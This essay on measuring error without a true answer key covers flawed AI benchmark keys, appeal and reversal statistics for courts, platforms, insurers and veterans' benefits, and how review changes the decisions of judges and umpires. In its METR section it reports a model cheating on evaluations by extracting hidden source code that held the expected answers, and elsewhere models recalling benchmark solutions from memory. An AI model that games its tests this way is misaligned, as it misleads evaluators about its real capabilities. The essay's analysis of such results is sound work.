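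Treating the output of these methods as the truth is therefore risky. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of 9,068 video snippets labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, uses Dawid and Skene's method to produce what it calls the "ground truth label" for each. In the terms used here, that label is a reference standard, and it could be wrong because the people who watched the videos may all have mistaken concentration for boredom.

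### Answer keys that were wrong

Tests of AI systems have the same problem, even though they usually come with an answer key. Somebody has to write the key, and in 2026 two well-known tests turned out to have many mistakes in theirs.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. In each one, an AI system gets a description of a real software fault and has to fix it without seeing the automatic tests that decide whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the bad ones. It later re-examined 138 of the 500 and found that at least 59.4% of those had seriously flawed tests or descriptions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

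In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description, such as repairs to two other faults. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

Without an answer key, OpenAI relied on people who could read each problem and explain what was wrong with its test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. Nobody seems to have given the same second check to problems that the engineers passed, which is one reason the true number of flawed problems may be higher than the reported minimum.

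The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose, not to all 500. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a test that rejects correct fixes would put a problem in that group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the full set (82 of 500) would be flawed. Choosing problems that a model failed is also a poor way to find tests with the opposite flaw, accepting wrong fixes.

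Even 16.4% matters, because if no honest system could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%. A system that has seen the answers can beat that limit, so a correct answer to a flawed problem is evidence that something has gone wrong. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. All the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory.

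OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro. The leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that test too, this time starting with software that read the models' failed attempts and flagged likely flaws in the test.

The mathematics test FrontierMath had a similar problem. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a note on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any scores changed. On 12 June, it reported in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original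 350.

Without a key, therefore, AI systems and then people checked the mathematics afresh. The order matters because an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI systems that take the test. If it "corrected" a right answer to the wrong one that most systems give, their scores would go up and the test would get worse. Human review is the main protection against this, provided the reviewers work through the problem themselves and don't just accept the AI's objection because it sounds convincing.

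Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the systems' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar. We would expect this if the errors had penalised every system about equally. A faulty answer key can still show which of two systems is better, even when it badly understates what both can do.

For some kinds of mathematics, a program can do the checking. A newer problem set from Epoch AI requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify each step. This removes nearly all doubt about the proof, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, because the software would also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem. People had already translated 50 of the 68 problems for an earlier project, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. Epoch warns that errors may remain.

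### One test and three scores

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, met a different difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results, depending on how one treats the cheating attempts.

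| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same attempts. Much of the gap comes from a choice about what to measure. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much work the system completes within the rules, but it may understate what the system can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the system credit for finding the answer sheet. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

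There may be ordinary errors as well. METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects, and it thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a system cheats.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. But the trend would be a poor guide to a system that broke from it, and the other scores came from OpenAI, which made the system and had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

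## What appeal outcomes reveal about error

Few institutions measure how often judges disagree by having two of them decide the same cases. Many more publish appeal results, and readers often mistake the reversal rate among reviewed decisions for the error rate among all decisions.

The court with 1,000 decisions shows how much the two can differ. Its reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, reversed 81 of the 170 appealed decisions, 72 correctly and 9 wrongly. The table compares this court (A) with two others whose reviewers are equally accurate.

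| Court | Wrong decisions out of 1,000 | Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Reversals | Reversal rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90 | 81 | 48% | 10% |
| B | 100 | 80 | 450 | 117 | 22% | 10% |
| C | 50 | 40 | 20 | 38 | 63% | 5% |

Courts A and B make the same number of mistakes, but B's reversal rate is less than half of A's because many more people appeal B's correct decisions. Court C makes half as many mistakes but has the highest reversal rate because hardly anyone there appeals without good reason.

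In general,

reversal rate = wk + (1 − w)(1 − k)

where w is again the share of wrong decisions among those appealed and k is the chance that the reviewer is right. Someone who knew that k was 90% could work back from Court A's 48% to find that 47% of the appealed decisions were wrong. But that would reveal nothing about the 830 decisions that nobody appealed.

### Appeals against online platforms

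The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced some of the largest appeal figures anywhere. Article 20 lets users complain to a platform that has restricted their post or account. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified settlement body independent of the platform. Someone who reported a post that the platform then left up can also use both routes. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight countries. The platforms pay for the procedure and must engage with it in good faith, but the settlement bodies' decisions do not bind them.

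In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

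The 30% and 52% figures cover only contested decisions, so they don't show how often platforms get decisions wrong overall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million records of moderation decisions to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. If that half-year was typical, users contested at most about 7% of all decisions, and platforms reversed about 2%. These estimates are rough because the counts of appeals and decisions cover different periods and platforms, and Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency and completeness in all eight platforms' reporting.

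The 52% comes from a much smaller group of users. Many of them had presumably already complained to the platform and lost, so the settlement bodies saw few of the errors that platforms were willing to admit. They also saw few of the users who gave up after the first refusal.

### What 59% and 88% measure

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives enough detail to follow the selection step by step. The Centre is a settlement body that covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform's decision was consistent with its policies. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour.

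| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 disputes in which it saw the content. Counting the default decisions as reversals raises the figure to 88% (9,092 of 10,285).

A default decision is evidence only that the platform did not cooperate, because the Centre never saw the post. If the Centre had seen every post, it might have overturned anywhere from 17% to 88% of the decisions.

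The 59% overturn rate does not represent even the disputes that users brought. Account suspensions made up 44% of eligible disputes, but platforms sent the Centre the content for fewer than 150 of these more than 5,000 disputes. Nearly three-quarters of the disputes the Centre could review were about posts that a platform had left up, partly because the Centre can see those posts by following the user's link. It overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to remove one, and 35% of suspensions. Weighting these rates by each type's share of eligible disputes would lower the average from 59% to about 49%. This estimate assumes that the suspensions the Centre could review were typical of all eligible suspension disputes.

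Overturn rates also depend on who brings the disputes. More than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up came from three civil society organisations that look for hate speech, partly to collect evidence of platforms' failings. The Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its disputes, compared with 64% for a Polish group. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of racist comments from Instagram, and the Centre sided with the organisation in all 20 cases reviewed so far. These groups do useful work, but an organisation that picks out the clearest violations will get a high overturn rate however good the platform's moderation is.

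Comparisons between platforms have the same weakness. The Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, and 58% of YouTube's. TikTok may be worse at recognising hate speech, or the people who complained about TikTok may have chosen stronger cases.

Finally, the average combines two opposite errors. A platform that removed posts more readily would probably leave up fewer violations and remove more innocent posts, and the 59% could go up or down depending on which users complained.

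The rates are higher at User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. User Rights first invites the platform to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended with the platform conceding. A platform that quickly concedes its obvious mistakes leaves the harder cases for review, which could lower the overturn rate among those cases.

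A platform may also leave its decision in place after an appeal body overturns it. According to Eder and colleagues, the content ended up as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions on the three organisations' disputes.

### A minimum number of errors

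Appeals can still establish a minimum level of error. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain how in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. All three work at Meta, but the paper is theoretical and uses no data from any platform.

Suppose a platform removes D posts, of which F are wrongful removals, and later reverses R of the removals on appeal. If every reversal is genuine, meaning that the removal really was wrong, then

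R ≤ F

because the reversed removals are some of the wrongful ones. This holds whoever appeals. The people who complain may be nothing like the people who don't, but that affects only how many wrongful removals are missing from the count.

The bound depends on four assumptions:

1. Every reversal in the count is of a removal in the group under study. A post that the platform removed in January and restored in March does not belong with March's removals.
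2. No removal counts twice.
3. The reviewer used the same evidence, the same policy and the same standard as the first decision. A post restored because the user supplied new context, or as a gesture of goodwill, doesn't count.
4. When the reviewer reverses a removal, it was wrong under the platform's policy.

"Wrong" here means contrary to the platform's own rules. If a platform bans all nudity, removing a photograph of a nude statue may be a foolish result of the rule without being an error in this sense.

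Reviewers make mistakes, so Agarwal and colleagues relax the last assumption. Let ε be the share of counted reversals that are not genuine. There are then at least (1 − ε)R wrongful removals. If the platform had promised beforehand that no more than a share b of these removals would be wrong, it has broken the promise when

(1 − ε)R/D > b

In their example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals, and has an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 posts. The reversals come to 4.7%. For the platform to have kept within its budget, the share of false reversals would have to be at least

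1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%

The platform also doesn't have to wait for all the appeals to arrive. If every reversal is genuine, it has missed its target once reversals pass 30,000, about 64% of the eventual total.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the 36.2% as a wide margin, since the platform would have to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted to have met its target. But even a good reviewer can be wrong that often if most appeals are against correct removals. Suppose only 20,000 of the million removals were wrong, well within the budget. All 20,000 users appeal, and so do 290,000 users whose posts the platform correctly removed. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time reverses 18,000 of the wrongful removals and 29,000 of the correct ones, which makes exactly 47,000. About 62% of the reversals are then false, and the platform has met its target.

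So who appeals doesn't affect the bound on genuine reversals, but it strongly affects the share of reversals that are genuine. The platform in this example would have granted only 15% of its appeals, which is a reason to doubt a low assumed ε. As a better check, Agarwal and colleagues suggest having people re-examine a sample of granted appeals without telling them the outcome.

### Why a low count proves little

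Genuine reversals give only a lower bound on the number of errors. Suppose 100,000 of the million removals were wrong, but only a tenth of those users appealed and the reviewer granted nine in ten of their appeals. That gives 9,000 genuine reversals, or 0.9% of removals, which is well under a 3% error budget even though the true error rate is 10%.

In some cases the number of reversals could not have exceeded the budget. If users could appeal only 25,000 of the million removals, there could be at most 25,000 reversals, however bad the moderation was. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative rather than as a pass. A platform can also lower its count by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

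Shared blind spots are harder to detect. Suppose an automated filter removes posts in which members of a minority use a slur about themselves, although the policy allows this. If the people who hear appeals learned the policy from the same faulty training material, they will make the same mistake as the filter and reverse few of the removals. Expert auditors with the same training could miss the problem too.

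Agarwal and colleagues show that a platform cannot judge the quality of its moderation by comparing reversals with an audit. Suppose experts check a random sample of removals, and the platform calculates the largest number of wrongful removals consistent with the results and raises an alarm if reversals exceed it. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, this limit rises along with the number of errors. Genuine reversals can exceed the limit only if it is too low or one of the assumptions is false. With a one-sided 97.5% limit and sound assumptions, there would be an alarm at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the moderation was. An alarm is a good reason to check the records, but the lack of one is not evidence that moderation is good.

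The same reasoning gives a minimum number of posts that a platform wrongly left up. Suppose the platform removes a million posts and later confirms, after users report them, that it missed another 140,000. Even if every removal was correct, it caught at most

1,000,000/1,140,000 = 87.7%

of the violating posts, so it can't have met a target of 95%. This calculation has to include every system that removes such posts. If a second filter caught another two million, leaving them out would make the platform look much worse than it was.

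The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but it does not require them to set a target in advance, so reversals cannot be compared with a promised level of accuracy. It also does not define accuracy, so a platform may measure it as the share of decisions that users did not get overturned. Rejecting more complaints would then raise the platform's reported accuracy.

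If two-thirds of the nearly 50 million reversals in the Commission's total were genuine, platforms made roughly 33 million or more decisions that were wrong by their own rules. The total cannot show which platforms made these errors or what share of all decisions they were.

### Denials of medical care

US health insurance shows how much the missing cases can matter. Medicare is the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers and require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully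 or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

These reversals amount to about 9% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807). If all of them were correct, at least 9% of denials were wrong. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the figure would be 98%. The high success rate of appeals does not narrow this range, because the patients who didn't appeal may have had equally good cases, or may not have appealed because their cases were weak.

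Even the 9% minimum may be too high. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the required documents the first time. If an insurer approves a treatment after the doctor sends a missing scan, the original denial may have been reasonable, which would violate the third assumption behind the minimum.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to avoid independent review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can harm the plan's public quality rating. The same article describes federal inspectors' findings on three kinds of care that patients need after leaving hospital. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

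| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 100 denials | Successful appeals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 | 8.4 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 | 7.2 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 | 2.1 |

Successful appeals make up a similar share of denials for all three types of care, and patients who ask for skilled nursing are the least likely to be denied and then win on appeal. Skilled nursing looks by far the worst when judged only by the share of appeals that succeed, which is 95%. KFF cites that rate in asking whether insurers routinely deny this care inappropriately. For any of the three types, insurers could also be wrongly denying other patients who never appeal.

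In 2025, the most recent year with figures, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This does not show that the rate fell from 80.7%, because the new figure covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers in two other markets, where outside review is not automatic, reversed 47% and 43%. The gap may mean that Medicare Advantage insurers make worse first decisions, or that the prospect of outside review makes them review appeals more carefully or give way more easily.

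Federal rules require the insurers to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals they are based on. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none. Without those counts, nobody can calculate even the minimum share of denials that were wrong.

### A random sample with lenient reviewers

Finding the true figure between 9% and 98% would require reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random sample of its own decisions for years, but the results show that random selection alone is not enough.

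The Board hears appeals from veterans who were refused government benefits, mostly disability benefits. A team of its lawyers checked a random 5–10% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error, so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision. A veteran who disagreed with the final decision could appeal to a separate court.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the review helped. The Board chose the drafts at random, so the reviewed decisions should have been no easier or harder than the others, and any difference in later results would be due to the review. The researchers found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court found fault with the decision.

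Meanwhile, the Board was reporting that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers, points out that when veterans appealed decisions the team had found free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time.

That comparison has the same selection problem as any other reversal rate. If veterans had appealed one in ten of the decisions the team passed, the court would have found fault with 7.5% of all those decisions, which would be compatible with an accuracy rate of 92.5%. Another result in the article is stronger evidence against the Board. Its team found faulty explanations at only one-sixth of the court's rate, and selection cannot explain that gap because both reviewed the same decisions.

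The team's definition of an error helps explain the gap. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from the government's audit office, explains that the lawyers looked for "undebatable" errors and recorded one only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could then ignore their advice, and the Board did not check whether anyone had corrected the decision. The published accuracy rate was therefore the share of decisions without an undebatable error, which could be high even if many decisions were wrong.

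Ho and colleagues argue that the Board's two aims conflicted, because every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate. One of them, David Ames, had run the review office. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

According to Curda, the court sent back all or part of over 80% of the cases it received in fiscal years 2019 to 2022, but about three-quarters of the recorded reasons were that the Board had not explained its decision adequately. The Board says the court rarely reverses it outright. A veteran whose case is sent back may lose again once the Board explains its decision better, so the court's findings don't show how many veterans were wrongly refused.

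The Board could estimate how often it wrongly refuses veterans by asking outside reviewers to decide, for a random sample of its decisions, whether each veteran qualified. In 2022 it checked 1,779 decisions made under its newer appeals process. A sample of that size would normally put the estimate within about two percentage points of the true rate, apart from any error caused by the reviewers' own mistakes.

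## How the prospect of review changes first decisions

Most judges know that someone may review their work. They may take more care because of it, or less, or they may start to favour whichever ruling is likely to cause them less trouble. The example of the court with 1,000 cases left out these effects to keep the arithmetic simple, so the court got 100 cases wrong whether or not anyone could appeal.

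### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Shavell (1995) modeled appeals as a way to correct errors already made. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, asks whether they can also prevent errors. In this later model, the judge may want to decide wrongly, perhaps because she has taken a bribe or has her own idea of what is proper. Both litigants know what the right decision is, and if either appeals, the appeals court imposes that decision. An appeal costs each side c.

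Suppose the right award is $100,000 and an appeal costs each side $20,000. The plaintiff will appeal any award below $80,000, and the defendant any award above $120,000. In general, nobody appeals an award d if

s − c ≤ d ≤ s + c

where s is the right award. A judge who would like to award only $50,000 knows that the plaintiff would appeal and get $100,000. She does better by awarding $80,000, which he will just put up with. The threat of an appeal has moved the award $30,000 closer to the right amount, and nobody has paid for an appeal.

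The threat of appeal has no effect on a judge who wants to award $90,000, because that is too close to the correct $100,000 for an appeal to be worthwhile. Cheaper appeals would restrain her more. If the state paid the whole cost of an appeal, she would have to award exactly $100,000, and the subsidy would cost the state nothing because nobody would appeal.

Shavell compares the threat of appeal with random checks of decisions. Suppose a wrong decision is worth $9,000 to the judge and an inspector checks one decision in ten. The penalty for a wrong decision would have to be more than $81,000 to deter her (0.9 × $9,000 ÷ 0.1), and the inspector would have to keep checking even if every decision was right. Appeals can avoid that work because litigants already know which decisions are wrong. But random checks with a large enough penalty would make the judge choose exactly the right award, while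 the threat of appeal lets her stay $20,000 away from it, so either system could be better.

### When the judge cannot predict who will appeal

The result that nobody appeals depends on the judge knowing what an appeal would cost the litigants. Suppose instead that an appeal would cost half of plaintiffs $10,000 and the other half $40,000, and the judge can't tell which kind she has. Suppose also that she favors the defendant, and that every dollar she saves him is worth a dollar to her.

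If she awards $90,000, no plaintiff appeals, and she gains $10,000. If she awards $60,000, half of them appeal, and she gains $40,000 only when they don't. With a reversal penalty of r, the second choice is worth

0.5 × $40,000 − 0.5r

to her on average. This is more than $10,000 if the penalty is below $20,000, so she takes the risk and half of the plaintiffs appeal. With a larger penalty, she awards $90,000.

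In Shavell's own version, the cost of appealing varies continuously. The judge always moves towards the right decision but never reaches it, so some litigants appeal. A larger penalty for reversal moves her closer, whereas it made no difference in the basic model because she always avoided an appeal. The system therefore costs money to run, possibly more than the better decisions are worth.

### When only one side can appeal

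In the basic model, either litigant can appeal, which discourages the judge from favoring one over the other. If only one of them can appeal, the prospect of appeal doesn't deter her from being too generous to that person. Shavell gives Social Security claimants and criminal defendants as examples of litigants with this one-sided right. A benefit examiner who wants to avoid reversals can approve more claims.

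In criminal cases, the same incentive could affect deterrence. Suppose someone will stand trial for a crime whether or not he commits it, and faces ten years in prison if convicted. If courts convict 80% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones, committing the crime adds seven years to his expected sentence (8 − 1). Appeals that free half of the convicted innocent people and nobody else would raise the difference to 7.5 years (8 − 0.5), strengthening deterrence as well as helping the innocent.

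But trial judges may respond to the risk of reversal by acquitting in more close cases. If they then convicted only 65% of guilty defendants, and 5% of innocent ones still ended up in prison, committing the crime would add six years to a person's expected time in prison. This loss depends on the assumption that a judge risks reversal only when she convicts.

### An unbiased judge who leans

The judge in Shavell's model needs restraining because she wants something other than the right decision. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) starts with a judge who has no such motive. The judge and the appeals court agree that every case has a correct outcome, but neither can be certain what it is. The loser decides how much effort to put into an appeal, and more effort makes him more likely to show the appeals court a real mistake.

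Biased rulings follow from two assumptions, that reversal is bad for the judge and that one litigant has more resources for an appeal. Reversals embarrass judges and force them to reopen cases, and litigants often have unequal resources. Hübert reports that about 25% of US federal civil cases filed in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer, but only about 3% had a defendant without one.

A simplified version, which fixes each litigant's chance of exposing a mistake, shows how the judge comes to lean. Let *p* be the probability that the plaintiff is in the right. An error that nobody corrects costs the judge H, because she cares about justice, and a reversal costs her r. If a wrong ruling against the plaintiff would lead to a reversal with probability A, and a wrong ruling against the defendant with probability B, she rules for the plaintiff when

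p[(1 − A)H + Ar] > (1 − p)[(1 − B)H + Br]

Suppose the plaintiff has no lawyer and would expose a mistaken ruling against him 20% of the time, while the defendant is a large company that would expose one against it 80% of the time. If a reversal is twice as bad for the judge as an uncorrected error, she rules for the plaintiff only if she is more than 60% sure that he is right, so he loses if she is 55% sure.

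If a reversal is only half as bad as an uncorrected error, the threshold falls to 40%, and she instead gives the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt because the company is better able to appeal a wrong decision. Cameron and Kornhauser's rule of deciding against the better-informed party relies on the same idea. Hübert's warning about favouring the stronger party therefore applies only to judges who dislike reversal strongly enough.

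### Working less because someone else will check

A judge may also take less care if she expects someone to correct her mistakes. Eberhard Feess and Roee Sarel examined how appeals affect judges' effort in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (2018). The basic problem appears in the simplified version above. Without review, avoiding an error is worth H to the judge. If review corrects a share k of her errors, it is worth

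(1 − k)H + kr

If review corrects 60% of a judge's errors and she doesn't mind being reversed, careful work is worth only 40% as much to her as it would be without review. If she minds a reversal twice as much as an uncorrected error, careful work is worth 160% as much. Review makes her work harder only if she minds being reversed more than she minds leaving an error in place.

At that point she also starts to lean towards the stronger party. So, with unequal litigants, a reversal penalty large enough to make her work harder can also bias her rulings. The bias may then undo some of the extra effort. Suppose reading the whole file could at most convince her that the plaintiff has a 55% chance of being right. If her threshold for ruling for the plaintiff is 60%, she will rule for the company whatever the file contains, so she has no reason to read it. Hübert likewise finds that appeals can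 lead an unbiased judge to put in less effort.

### Tennis umpires before and after review

Line calls in tennis offer a test of these ideas because some tournaments had cameras recording where balls landed before they allowed players to challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024; last revised November 2026) compares 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it, all from 2005 to 2008, using the Hawk-Eye reading as the reference standard.

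The records did not include the officials' original calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, an official must have called it in. The researchers used records of challenges to identify calls that review had reversed, and checked their method against video.

After review began, officials called the closest balls "in" more often. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

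Neither of these changes is significant at the 5% level under the study's strictest test. The contrast between the two sides of the line is significant under that test when the researchers also count balls up to 40 mm inside. But when they compare only tournaments they observed both with and without review, the contrast shrinks from 14.5 points to 10.2 and is no longer significant.

The evidence that officials made fewer mistakes overall is weaker. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8% of its earlier level, but the standard error is 0.8 points, so there may have been no change. Officials do not seem to have become careless overall, although their error rate on the very closest serves rose by 7.3 percentage points.

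*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of baseball umpires, reports that an earlier version of the paper attributed the shift to the psychological burden of being overruled. The latest version puts more weight on what happens after a reversal. If a player successfully challenges a wrong "in" call, the point is usually over. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so after a reversal the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

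The correction rates support this emphasis. Review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. An official who only wanted fewer reversals therefore had reason to call more balls out, but officials called more balls in. Being overruled on an "out" call may well have been worse for them. Embarrassment could be part of the reason, but Almog and colleagues say they cannot separate it from learning, pressure from supervisors, or a wish to avoid the extra decision.

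During matches, officials also became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on close balls after a call was reversed, especially when the reversed call had been "out". Failed challenges had less effect, so the officials seem to have responded to the reversal as well as to the challenge.

The table shows the errors left per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between the matches. The middle row applies the same correction rates to the mistakes that officials made before review.

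| | Wrong "in" calls left | Wrong "out" calls left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Review, if first calls had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Review, with the calls officials made | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls are equally bad, as they presumably are, more or less, in tennis, the change in first calls made review about a third more valuable. But the change also left more wrong "in" calls, and it would have made review less valuable if one of those were more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. A hospital that introduced a second check on diagnoses would have more reason to worry if its doctors started to miss more diseases in order to raise fewer false alarms.

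### Baseball umpires in 2026

Baseball umpires' bias shifted toward calling fewer strikes in 2026. Lee and colleagues studied more than four million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026, using the umpire's original call even where a challenge had overturned it. The strike zone that umpires called shrank in 2026 by more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons would predict. The umpires' noise, measured by how sharply they separated balls from strikes at the edge of that zone, stayed on trend.

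Umpires called strikes on 25% of fastballs that were outside the zone but within three inches of its edge, down from an average of 42% in earlier seasons. They called balls on 15% of fastballs that were just as close to the edge but inside the zone, the same as before. For changeups, a slower pitch, that second kind of error rose from 13% to 18%, so calling a smaller zone also led umpires to miss more strikes. Some of the improvement may also come from how the study measures errors, because it judges every season by the 2026 zone and umpires in earlier seasons were working to a different rule.

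These results don't isolate the effect of review. Every umpire began working under the challenge system at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the league redefined the strike zone that same season. Lee and colleagues adjust for the new definition but do not claim that the challenges caused the change in umpires' calls.

Advice from the system's operator could also improve an umpire's calls, even if no player ever challenged him. Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has a hidden feature* repeats a report by ESPN's Jeff Passan that umpires can talk to the operator during a game and learn that they are calling strikes too far off the plate.

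According to FanSided's *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected*, called strikes on borderline pitches fell from 2.1% of all pitches in 2024 to 1.6% in 2025, before players could challenge calls in regular-season games. They fell only slightly further, to 1.5%, in the first third of 2026. FanSided thinks umpires were preparing for the challenge system. That is possible, but any other change in 2025 would fit the timing equally well.

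Comparisons within a game avoid some of these problems, because the zone and the league's instructions stay the same. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after the cameras overturned a decision with their calls after the cameras upheld one. When the cameras changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's zone grew at the edge where he had made the mistake. It tended to shrink after the opposite correction, but that result could be due to chance. By the start of the umpire's next game, neither effect was detectable. The study is not an experiment, because players choose which calls to challenge, but the pattern resembles what happened in tennis.

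Almog and colleagues also cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and others, 2026) as showing that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. Pressure could become uneven when one team runs out of challenges. The umpire would then be in much the same position as Hübert's judge facing one strong litigant and one weak one.

### Publicity, pay and reasons

A league or court can decide who sees a reversal. In tennis and baseball, the whole stadium sees it within seconds. Television viewers could already see some of the officials' mistakes in Hawk-Eye replays before players could challenge calls. Review made exposure more immediate and also changed the result of the point, and the tennis study cannot separate the effects of these two changes. A league or court that expects public embarrassment to distort close calls could send corrections privately, as baseball's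 operator apparently does. But private corrections may be easier to ignore. The Board of Veterans' Appeals told its judges privately about errors in their drafts, and the later results showed no appreciable benefit.

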